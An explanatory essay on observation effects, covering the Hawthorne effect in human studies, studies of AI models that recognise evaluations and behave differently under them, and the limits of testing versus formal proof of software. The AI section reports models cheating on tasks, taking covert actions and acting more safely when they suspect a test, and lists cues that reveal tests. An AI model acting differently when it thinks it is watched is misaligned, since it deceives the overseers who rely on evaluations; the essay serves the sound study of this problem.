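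*Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) collected 19 studies designed to detect the effect, 12 of which found at least some sign of it. For yes-or-no outcomes, it combined the results as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a behaviour with and without the study's influence. A ratio of 1 means no effect. The overall ratio was 1.17, which would raise a 50% chance of doing something to about 54%. For the five randomised trials, it was only 1.06, and the confidence interval included 1.

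These averages conceal enormous variation:

- Hospital staff used hand rub on 29% of the occasions that called for it when a nurse watched them covertly, and on 45% when they knew about the study.
- Paediatricians prescribed antibiotics for viral infections in 46% of unobserved consultations and 17% of recorded ones.
- Swedes whom researchers had interviewed before an election were slightly more likely to vote than those interviewed afterwards (95% against 93%).
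- Obstetricians estimated babies' weights no more accurately when they knew that somebody was studying their accuracy.

A newer review casts doubt on the larger figures. Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, found an odds ratio of 1.41 across 15 studies. It was 1.79 in the seven weakest studies and 1.04 in the eight better ones, which is too close to 1 to count as an effect, so much of the apparent effect may come from poor study design. But the randomised trials may also have tested a milder form of observation. In the five that McCambridge and colleagues pooled, participants were interviewed or filled in a questionnaire, which is presumably easier to ignore than a researcher standing in the room.

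A camera may be easier to ignore too. In *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research*, Herath, Kulas and colleagues (2026) estimate from nine studies that 15% of people change their behaviour because of a camera. This figure relies on self-reports, and people may not notice or admit that they changed their behaviour.

### Several causes under one name

When a researcher is present, a hospital nurse might wash her hands more carefully because she enjoys the attention, wants to help the study, or worries about a bad report. Each of these would count as a Hawthorne effect, but they call for different remedies.

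The best available test of attention alone was a study of household electricity use. *Hawthorne Effect with Transient Behavioral and Biochemical Changes* describes how a random sample of customers received five postcards saying they were part of a study of electricity use, and cut their use by 2.7%. Nobody visited them, but they could easily have guessed that the researchers would approve of saving electricity, so even this experiment did not separate the effect of attention from the wish to please.

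The psychologist H. M. Parsons argued in 1974 that experimenters overlook feedback, meaning the way the consequences of people's own performance change what they do. A worker who earns more when output rises has a reason to find quicker methods, whether or not a scientist is watching. Another Hawthorne experiment gives this some support. Franke and Kaul report that when five other relay workers went onto small-group pay, their output rose by 12.6%, and it fell again when the old pay scheme returned.

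The women in the relay room may also have worked faster out of fear. They had seen managers remove two of their colleagues, and the Depression made any job more valuable. Pleasure at being noticed and fear of dismissal could produce the same rise in output, but a manager trying to repeat the success would draw opposite lessons from them.

The psychiatrist Martin Orne studied people's wish to help the experimenter. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962), he reports that acquaintances asked to do five push-ups as a favour typically replied "Why?", while others who had agreed to take part in an experiment replied "Where?" Orne's team also tried to find a task so pointless that subjects would refuse to continue. They gave subjects about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, and the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, before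 the subjects did. Even when told to tear up each finished sheet, subjects carried on for hours, and later explained that they had taken the task for something like a test of endurance.

Orne concluded that subjects try to work out what an experiment is for and then, often without realising it, behave in the way that would make it succeed. He called the cues that reveal the hypothesis "demand characteristics". They include rumours, the laboratory's appearance and the procedure itself. For example, anybody who takes the same test before and after a treatment can guess that the researchers expect a change.

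To test the idea, Orne's laboratory imitated a sensory deprivation experiment but left out the deprivation. Subjects spent four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. Some first signed an alarming release form and saw a red "panic button". Ten others had no button and were told they were the control group. The first group differed from the controls in the direction Orne had predicted on 13 of 14 measures, although only 6 of the differences were significant, even at a lenient 10% threshold. The cues alone seem to have produced some of the symptoms that earlier researchers had attributed to sensory deprivation.

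A wish to please can bias results in either direction. Orne suspected that subjects who see the hypothesis too clearly may try so hard to be honest that they bias the result against it.

McCambridge and colleagues wanted researchers to stop using the label "Hawthorne effect" without qualification. It covers mechanisms that sometimes contradict one another, and researchers mostly use it after the fact to explain a disappointing result. Sixty years of use had produced little understanding. In *Research participation effects*, McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne (2014) proposed the term "research participation effects" instead. According to *Interpreting Null Findings from Trials of Alcohol Brief Interventions*, it includes the effects of signing a consent form, of disappointment at being assigned to the control group, and of answering questions about one's own behaviour. The new term is even broader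 than the old one, but it prompts researchers to ask which aspect of participation made the difference. They can then vary that aspect in an experiment, as McCarney and colleagues varied follow-up.

### What a control group can and cannot fix

Berkhout and colleagues became interested in the Hawthorne effect because of their own trial, which tested whether posters and pamphlets in French doctors' waiting rooms persuade patients to get a flu vaccination. Vaccination rose by about 3% both in practices with the posters and in those without them, but fell by 2.4% in the district as a whole. Because the two groups did equally well, the posters probably had no effect. But the results from both groups would have misled anyone who wanted to know how many patients get vaccinated outside a trial.

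The arithmetic is simple. Let $b$ be the average outcome when nobody is watching, $t$ the effect of the treatment and $o$ the effect of observation. If observation affects both groups equally, then

$$\text{control} = b + o, \qquad \text{treated} = b + t + o,$$

and subtracting one from the other leaves $t$. The observation effect has cancelled out of the comparison, but neither group's result reveals $b$. Suppose nurses clean their hands on 30% of occasions when alone, an observer adds 20 points and a training course adds 5. A trial with observers in both groups will find 50% and 55%. It measures the benefit of the course correctly and makes hand-washing look far more common than it is.

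The effect of observation does not cancel if the treated and control groups respond to it differently. The course might teach nurses what the observers are looking for, which would add a further amount $i$ to the treated group only. The trial would then report $t + i$. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found a similar pattern in experiments on moral licensing, the tendency to behave less well after doing something good. The difference between treated and control groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations when nobody observed the participants and 0.65 when somebody explicitly did. The meta-analysis compared separate experiments, which may have differed in other ways, but a fivefold gap is hard to explain if the effect of observation always cancels.

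Giving both groups equal attention protects a comparison only if they respond to it equally. Blinding helps because participants who don't know which group they are in, or what the researchers hope to find, have less reason to respond differently. Researchers should also check whether the blinding worked, but Orne warned that they may not want to know. A subject who admits to having guessed the hypothesis spoils the data, so subject and researcher both have a motive to pretend it didn't happen. Orne's remedy was to describe the procedure to people who had not gone through it and ask how they would have behaved. If their answers match the real results, cues about what the researchers expect may be enough to explain those results.

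None of this recovers $b$, which requires measurements that people don't notice. *Twelve Tips for Recognizing and Addressing the Adverse Effects of Medical Education* cites a study in which actors visited clinics as unannounced patients, and only 5% of clinicians cleaned their hands before examining them. Covert observation raises problems of consent, and it gets harder if subjects know some of their patients may be actors. AI testers face a similar difficulty with evaluation awareness, since a model may classify a realistic task as a likely test.

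Routine records, such as electoral rolls and prescriptions, avoid some of these problems because people create them whether or not a study is going on. But they contain only what somebody already had a reason to write down, and a study can change what people record. In one study that McCambridge and colleagues reviewed, paramedics who had received a memo about the research documented patients' medication and allergies more often. Where none of these methods is practical, researchers can wait for people to get used to their presence. In another study from the review, patients reported better care when researchers sat in on consultations, but the improvement had disappeared after 10 to 15 consultations.

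A hospital that managed to measure hand-washing both with and without an observer would still have to choose which rate to act on. The observed rate is closer to a measure of capability, because staff who clean their hands in front of a researcher evidently know how. The unobserved rate measures propensity, which patients' risk of infection depends on. If the observed rate is high and the unobserved rate is low, more training is unlikely to help.

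## AI models that recognise a test

Language models, like hospital staff, sometimes behave differently when they appear to be under observation. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, compare this to the Hawthorne effect. They use the word "aware" loosely and don't mean that a model's awareness is like a person's. The problem already affects safety decisions. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

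A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without changing its behaviour. Researchers use different methods to study recognition, mentions and changes in behaviour, and a model's result on one is a poor guide to its result on another. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) computed 15 correlations between their experiments on open models, and only one was statistically significant.

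### Can a model tell?

To find out whether a model can recognise a test, researchers usually show it the transcript of a conversation and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The highest scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents, as Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench*.

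Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 new transcripts. They asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether the exchange was meant to get a task done or to measure performance. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test:

$$P(\text{eval}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k,$$

where $K$ is the number of questions and $v_k$ is 1 for "test" and 0 for "real use". Asking about tests may itself make a model say "test" more often. If this raises every transcript's score equally, the order of the transcripts doesn't change, so neither does the AUROC. But if it mostly raises the scores of ambiguous real conversations, the AUROC will be too low.

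The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each beat their company's older ones. Li and colleagues regard these scores as an upper limit on how well models recognise tests unprompted, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one otherwise. This assumes that models answer the questions honestly, which nobody has checked.

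The choice of transcripts also affects the scores. All the models rated real conversations as more natural when a Claude model had written the replies, and the model that wrote the replies accounted for 11% of the variation in scores.

Some models that seem to recognise a test may only be recognising its format. Nayan and colleagues tested 37 models whose weights anyone can download, and 24 did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, compared with the 0.819 they cite for people. They then varied format and purpose separately, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622. One version of Google's Gemma 2 fell from 0.676 to 0.508 because it classified nearly everything in benchmark format as a test. The larger commercial models may also owe part of their success to recognising format.

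### Does it say so?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can search this text for remarks about being tested. Developers publish the resulting rates, but a low rate is hard to interpret because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. When the institute asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. Yet the share of interactions in which the model mentioned being tested unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, which on its own would suggest that the newer model noticed fewer tests.

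Researchers can also look inside a model. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Heidari and colleagues recorded these for 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt stated that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences to find the direction that separates the two:

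$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(a_i^{\text{real}} - a_i^{\text{test}}\right), \qquad s(x) = \frac{a(x)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations, and $s(x)$ is the score of a new prompt $x$. The score is higher when the prompt's activations look more like those for real use. At the best layer, it separated benchmark questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six open models examined. The two sets of prompts differ in style as well as purpose, so format may again explain some of that success.

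At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no mention of a test, and the correlation between the internal score and the mentions never exceeded 0.19. That figure should be compared with a maximum of roughly 0.39, the highest rank correlation that even a perfect internal score could reach if only about 5% of answers mentioned a test. But for most of the models, directions chosen at random predicted the mentions about as well as the internal score did, so the score was a poor guide to what the model would write.

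Nobody can yet reliably tell from a single conversation whether a model has recognised a test without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, then tried three families of methods for reading the model's activations. None consistently predicted when the symbol would appear.

### Does it act differently?

To answer this, researchers have to change whether the model recognises a test while keeping the task the same. Some change the model's internal signal, some edit its written reasoning, and others add a sentence to the prompt.

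Abdelnabi and Salem changed the signal inside AI models that accompanies remarks about being tested. They wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests that were identical except for a detail such as a web address, which looked real in one version and obviously made up in the other. They located the signal, a direction in the activations, from three open models' reasoning about these requests, then adjusted the models' weights to strengthen or weaken it. In Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B, strengthening the signal raised the share of answers that mentioned a test from 17.7% to 57.9%, and weakening it lowered the share to 0.8%.

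The effect on behaviour varied across tasks and models. The models' compliance did not change significantly on the original requests or on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, but their behaviour did change on a third set of tasks, which called for tools. When these tasks were obviously hypothetical, strengthening the signal made the models carry out more of the harmful ones, so a test would make them look worse than they are. On realistic tasks, strengthening the signal increased harmful actions in some models, but in Qwen3 weakening it doubled them. A tester who measured Qwen3 while it recognised the test would therefore have thought it safer than it was.

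Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, edited the model's written reasoning instead. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, written by one of them, reports that the model took more covert actions after they removed the passages about being tested.

The simplest way to influence whether a model thinks it is being tested is to add a sentence to the prompt. Nayan and colleagues tried this with HarmBench requests on 35 models. Average compliance fell from 18.0% to 12.2% when they added that the situation was real, and to 13.2% when they added that a grader would assess the response. If models were simply behaving better in tests, these two statements should have had opposite effects. Perhaps both just make the request seem more serious. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in a few mid-sized models, in one case by 30 points.

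### Studies that seem to disagree

Donnelly and colleagues summarise three other studies from 2026 that are hard to reconcile. Knecht and colleagues added remarks about being tested to open models' reasoning, or removed them, and found at most small effects on the answers. Aranguri and Bloom, at the interpretability company Goodfire, found that models often behave more safely when they mention a test, which suggests that safety scores are inflated. Deckenbach and colleagues found that models may also get better safety scores if their training included information about how evaluations are designed, even if they never mention a test.

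These results don't strictly contradict one another. Aranguri and Bloom report a correlation, and a blatantly dangerous request might cause both the remark about testing and the refusal. In that case, deleting the remark would change nothing, as Knecht and colleagues found. Deleting a remark also leaves whatever produced it in place. If recognition affects behaviour without passing through the written reasoning, as Deckenbach and colleagues' result suggests, editing the reasoning would not detect that effect. The models also differ, as the one that took more covert actions after editing was a developer's own, whereas Knecht and colleagues used open models.

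Hsu and Arnesen (2026) work at OpenAI, so in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* they could compare tests with decisions that models had made in real use. The tasks were long ones in which an agent met a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations, whereas most people worry that models do better when tested. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose.

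Telling a model in the prompt that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its score. Telling it the correct purpose of the test raised its score substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it.

Suppose a model handles 70% of warnings correctly when it makes no guess about the purpose of a test, 90% when it guesses right and 50% when it guesses wrong. If right and wrong guesses are equally common, its average stays at 70%, and an experimenter who looks only at the average will see no effect from recognising the test. If the test has an obvious purpose, nearly all the guesses are right and the same model scores close to 90%. This could explain why some studies find inflated safety scores and others find almost nothing. Orne similarly argued that human subjects act on their guesses about an experiment's hypothesis. Nobody has yet tested this explanation on the models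 and tasks from all these studies, and it doesn't explain every result. When Apollo tested Meta's model Muse Spark, the model took covert actions even though its reasoning named Apollo and described the scenarios as "classic alignment honeypots", according to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*.

### The newest figures

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line at the start of the prompt telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour", it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it.

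This is a big change, but it comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The line was also the most telling of several from an earlier experiment, so other wordings might have a smaller effect. It also reveals more than the fact of a test, because a model that reads that a benchmark measures its behaviour can infer that the score depends on how it does the task as well as on the result. The drop may therefore be another case of a model responding to the purpose of a test, as in Hsu and Arnesen's experiment.

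The other figure comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document in which the company reports its safety tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models.

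As cheema points out, the system card gives little or no indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. The 43% figure therefore does not mean that 43% of the model's good behaviour was an act. A model that recognised a test and decided to explain its refusal more fully might count the same as one that decided not to steal a password. The score also relies on a judge's reading of internal evidence. To find out whether recognition changed a choice, Anthropic would have to rerun the transcript with the signal suppressed and compare the results.

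### Models and human subjects

McCarney and colleagues had to compare separate groups of dementia patients, because they could not give the same patient both levels of attention without the first affecting the second. An AI tester can instead run identical copies of a model on the same task, change one word for half of them, and repeat this thousands of times. The tester can also read some of what happens inside the model and directly strengthen or weaken a signal there, which the Hawthorne experimenters could not do with workers.

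In other respects, models are harder to study than people. A nurse may not notice an observer at the end of the ward, but a model processes every word of its prompt, including clues such as a made-up web address or an unusually tidy folder. People can also get used to being watched, but a model usually starts each conversation from the same state, so it can't.

Models may also have been trained on descriptions of the tests, because researchers publish their methods, scenarios and results online, where developers collect training data. Muse Spark's reasoning mentioned both Apollo and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and both names presumably came from its training. A psychologist can exclude a volunteer who has read every paper from the laboratory, but a developer can't easily find a capable model whose training data includes nothing about AI testing. Heidari and colleagues found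 that the internal distinction between tests and real use already existed in base models, before any training as an assistant.

Explanations of human behaviour, such as enjoyment of attention or fear of a bad report, don't carry over well to models either. A model could behave differently in tests simply because training rewarded different responses in situations that looked like tests, or because it learned from text how test-takers behave. Neither explanation requires a wish to please anyone. Li and colleagues cite work showing that some reasoning about tests emerged in OpenAI's o3 purely from training for capability, without any training aimed at safety.

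### More realistic tests

An obvious remedy is to make tests look more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI takes the beginnings of real conversations, with personal details removed, and has the new model continue them, so most of the text is authentic. Anthropic's Siren instead places agents in realistic simulations designed to tempt them into misbehaving, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026).

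Using convincing details and replaying past conversations should both make a test harder to recognise. If a model reacts to a fake web address, a convincing one removes that reaction. But replayed conversations still carry traces of the older model that wrote them. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of a conversation, and the original model's style still affected whether the conversation looked real.

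A more stubborn problem is that some situations are suspicious however well the tester builds them. Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 is a test. An unguarded chance to copy a company's secret files comes up in 1 test in 100, but in only 1 real conversation in a million. The odds that such a chance is part of a test are then

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.01}{0.999 \times 0.000001} \approx 10,$$

or about 91%, even if every detail is perfect. A model that has learned roughly how often such things happen would be right to suspect a test. Replaying real conversations avoids this problem, but only for situations that have already occurred, and safety evaluators often care most about the ones that haven't. METR raised a related concern when it reviewed Anthropic's case for the safety of Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, it rated the claim that the model can't hide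 misaligned goals as "Uncertain", noting that artificial temptations are less informative when models can recognise them.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) discusses evaluation awareness together with external validity, or how far a result holds outside the test. The company combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, simulated deployment, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring real use is the closest equivalent to sending unannounced patients into a clinic. It measures the behaviour that matters, but much of the evidence comes only after people have started relying on the model.

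Another option is to accept that models will recognise tests and train them to behave the same way regardless. cheema calls this evaluation invariance, and Anthropic asks for it in its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. But to check whether the training worked, testers still have to compare behaviour in tests with behaviour elsewhere.

### What "unobserved" means for a model

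Nurses have hand-washing habits before a hospital begins to study them, including habits when they are alone, whether or not anyone measures those. A model's habits as an assistant come largely from training in which people or programs scored its answers, so it has no earlier period of unscored work to compare with. Developers may also record and monitor real conversations, so "unobserved" can't simply mean that nobody is looking.

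It could mean "in real use", which is roughly the definition that Hsu and Arnesen chose. They compare a model's performance in a test with its performance on real decisions that depend on a comparable distinction. But models sometimes flag real messages as possible tests too. Donnelly and colleagues had the open model Qwen3.5-27B answer messages that real people had sent to a chatbot. It remarked in 9.5% of its answers that the user might be testing it, compared with 14.0% on HarmBench. Some of the chatbot's users probably were testing it, which makes the distinction between tests and real use even less clear.

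"Unobserved" could also mean "when the model does not suspect a test". Imagine a model that misbehaves in 10% of conversations when it has no such suspicion and in 2% when it does. It suspects a test in 80% of test conversations and 10% of real ones. The rates of misbehaviour are then

$$\text{tests: } 0.2 \times 10\% + 0.8 \times 2\% = 3.6\%,$$
$$\text{real use: } 0.9 \times 10\% + 0.1 \times 2\% = 9.2\%,$$

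and 10% with the suspicion removed altogether. A company estimating how much harm the model will do this year needs the 9.2%. Someone worried about what it would do if it became confident that nobody was checking needs the 10%. That figure is harder to get, because switching off an internal signal can damage the model. When Heidari and colleagues pushed the signal too far in one model, it returned empty answers.

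Each of these quantities is well defined once somebody specifies it. Better instruments would measure them more accurately but would not settle every disagreement. For example, a model might suspect a test in every conversation, including real ones, and behave well in all of them. Its test results would perfectly predict its behaviour in real use. One evaluator might approve it because it does no harm, while another might object that its good behaviour depends on a false belief that it could lose at any time.

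## Programs proved correct, and the bugs found in them

Evaluators only see how an AI system behaves on the inputs they try, however carefully they design the test. Ordinary software has the same problem. Engineers worked out long ago how many tests it takes to rule out rare failures, and the number is often more than anyone could run. Some turned to mathematical proof instead, because a proof can cover every input at once.

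### How much testing can show

Suppose a program fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs, and a tester tries $n$ inputs chosen independently. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ tests without a failure, $3/n$ is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. Three hundred clean tests support only the claim that the program fails less than 1% of the time.

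Requirements for life-critical software, such as flight controls, can be as strict as one failure in a billion hours. By the same rule, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one machine, or 114 years with 10,000 machines running at once.

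They also examine two shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. For one program in their data, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority's output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together in about three of every trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

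The $3/n$ rule also assumes that the test inputs resemble those the program will receive in use. An attacker looks for the rare input that causes a failure, so a low average failure rate offers little protection against one.

### Proving a sorting routine correct

A correctness proof needs a specification, which is the precise statement of what a program must do. For a routine that sorts numbers, the specification has two clauses, and both must hold for every possible list:

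1. The output is in order, so no number is larger than the one after it.
2. The output keeps every element, so each number appears exactly as often as it did in the input.

A simple sorting routine sets the first number aside, sorts the rest in the same way, and then inserts the first number into the result. To insert a number $x$ into a sorted list, it puts $x$ at the front if the list is empty or if $x \le h$, where $h$ is the list's first number. Otherwise it leaves $h$ where it is and inserts $x$ into the rest of the list.

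The proof begins with insertion. The claim is that inserting $x$ into a sorted list gives a sorted list that contains $x$ and everything that was there before. This is obvious for an empty list. Now assume that the claim is true for lists of length $k$, and take a sorted list of length $k+1$ that starts with $h$. If $x \le h$, the routine puts $x$ in front, and the list is still in order. If $x > h$, the routine inserts $x$ into the remaining $k$ numbers, and by assumption the result is in order and contains $x$ and all $k$ numbers. None of these, including $x$, is smaller than $h$, so the list is still in order with $h$ at the front. The claim is therefore true for length $k+1$. Since it is true for length 0, it is true for 1, then 2, and so on for every length.

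The same argument works for the whole routine. An empty list is already sorted. If the routine correctly sorts lists of length $k$, then given $k+1$ numbers it correctly sorts all but the first, and the claim about insertion shows that it then puts the first number in the right place. This short argument covers infinitely many lists. In practice, engineers write such arguments in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker confirms every step.

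Suppose the engineer forgets the second clause. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list then meets the specification, because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order. The proof is correct and takes one line. The engineer might carelessly fix this by requiring only that every number in the input appear somewhere in the output, but a program that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 would still meet the specification.

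### The trusted base of an operating system

The trusted base is everything a correctness proof assumes but does not check. For the sorting routine, it includes the two clauses, the proof checker, the hardware, and the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the processor. A mistake in any of these can cause a program that has been proved correct to fail.

The best-known attempt to prove a large piece of software correct is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a bug in it can undermine everything else on the computer. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes how the team wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do, a more detailed specification, and 8,700 lines of C code. They then proved that the code does only what the detailed specification allows, and that the detailed specification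 allows only what the abstract one does. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says the proof covers 7,500 of those lines and, if printed, would make a stack of paper half a metre high.

Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, roughly nine of which went into tools and libraries. Before the team began verifying the C code in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another processor had revealed 16 defects in the kernel. Formal verification revealed another 144. Most of those in the C code were simple slips, such as typos and misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or created security holes. Student projects are not a serious testing campaign, so the comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of proof over testing.

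Klein and colleagues accept the cynic's objection that such a proof shows only that the program has exactly the same bugs as its specification. But they reply that the abstract specification is a third of the size of the C code and uses simpler concepts, so it is easier to reason about. The proof also rules out whole classes of bugs, such as crashes and infinite loops, as long as its assumptions hold.

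In 2009 those assumptions included a correct compiler. Automatic tools have since made that assumption unnecessary for some processors by checking the compiled program directly. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists the hardware, about 340 lines of low-level assembly code, 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and devices that can write directly to memory. It also identifies a false assumption in the proof that secrets do not leak. The proof assumes that the model includes every channel through which they could leak, but the model leaves out timing, so an attacker might still learn something from how long an operation takes.

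AI has made proofs of this kind much quicker to produce. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a Unix-like kernel of 6,657 lines, in 102 days. The proof is 1.6 million lines long, about 240 for every line of the kernel, but nobody has to read it because a proof checker verifies it. The proof also covers the start-up code, the assembly code and the compiled program, which seL4's original proof assumed to be correct. People still had to plan the proof and help design the specifications, and the researchers' instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

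Their main theorem limits what the computer may print. If a user types `echo hello world`, for example, it may print "hello world" or one of several listed errors. A computer that never printed anything would also satisfy the theorem, just as a program returning an empty list satisfied the careless sorting specification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can rule this out by running xv6 and watching it print.

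The project found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official model of the RISC-V processor, which was part of the trusted base.

In *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) survey more than 30 verified systems in use outside laboratories, including an airport shuttle at Roissy near Paris and software for the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Verifying the Sizewell B software took 250 person-years. They avoid calling any of these systems "bug-free", because engineers can only verify a program against a particular specification and under certain assumptions.

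### Looking for bugs in proved software

Engineers can test proved software to see whether the proofs made a difference. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes such a test of compilers. The team's tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. The testers translate each program with several compilers, run the versions and compare the outputs. If one output differs from the rest, the compiler that produced it is probably wrong, so the testers don't need to know the correct result in advance. Over three years the team reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler it tested, including some used for safety-critical equipment, silently mistranslated at least one valid program.

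One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, which has a proof that its output behaves as the original C program should. Yang and colleagues found six bugs that made it produce wrong code, all in the front end, which the proof did not cover. In one case the translated program treated −1 as larger than 1. They also found that CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. CompCert could therefore produce an invalid instruction, although the next tool in the chain caught it.

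The proved parts did much better. Most of the optimisation happens in a compiler's middle section, and Csmith had found bugs there in every other compiler tested. It found none in CompCert's middle section, even after about six years of processor time. CompCert's main developer responded to the front-end bugs by extending the proof to more of the front end.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data on several computers. The rules by which the computers stay consistent, called protocols, are notoriously hard to implement. After more than eight months of searching, the team had found 16 bugs but none in the proved protocols. Eleven were in the layer that connects the proved code to the network and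 disk, three in the verification tools and two in the specifications. For example:

- Verdi assumed that reading from the network once would always return a complete request, and it crashed when only part of one had arrived.
- One of Verdi's proved functions worked through a list by calling itself again for each entry, as the sorting routine above does. It ran out of memory when another computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, because the proof did not consider memory.
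- If the program that searches for proofs crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that the code had passed, even if the code contained a statement that was plainly false.

The team also read a year of bug reports for four similar systems without proofs and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing totals, because these systems were larger and had many more users. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the research, adds that the proved parts may still have bugs that nobody has found. But Fonseca and colleagues give a convincing explanation for the pattern, which is that a proved part can fail only if the programmer makes a mistake and another mistake in the specification or the tools happens to hide it.

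IronFleet's developers disputed that one of the specification bugs was a bug. A client that gets no reply sends its request again, so a server may receive the same request twice. IronFleet filtered out duplicates, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. If the request were a bank transfer, the customer could pay twice. The developers already knew about the omission. They had set out to prove a property called linearizability, which in their view did not include carrying out each request exactly once, and they added a comment to the code to make this clear. A better proof checker would not have settled the dispute, because the two groups disagreed about what the specification should have required.

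Engineers can find such omissions before users do. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that randomly disables parts of a program and checks whether the damaged program still passes verification. If it does, the specification probably doesn't require something the program does. The tool can't reveal a requirement that both the programmer and the specification's author forgot.

The most recent test involved a program that AI agents had both written and proved. The program, lean-zip, is a version of the common compression library zlib in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs. One of its main theorems covers any data $d$ smaller than a gigabyte:

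$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d)) = d.$$

Two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy this equation too, but lean-zip also has proofs about the compression method itself.

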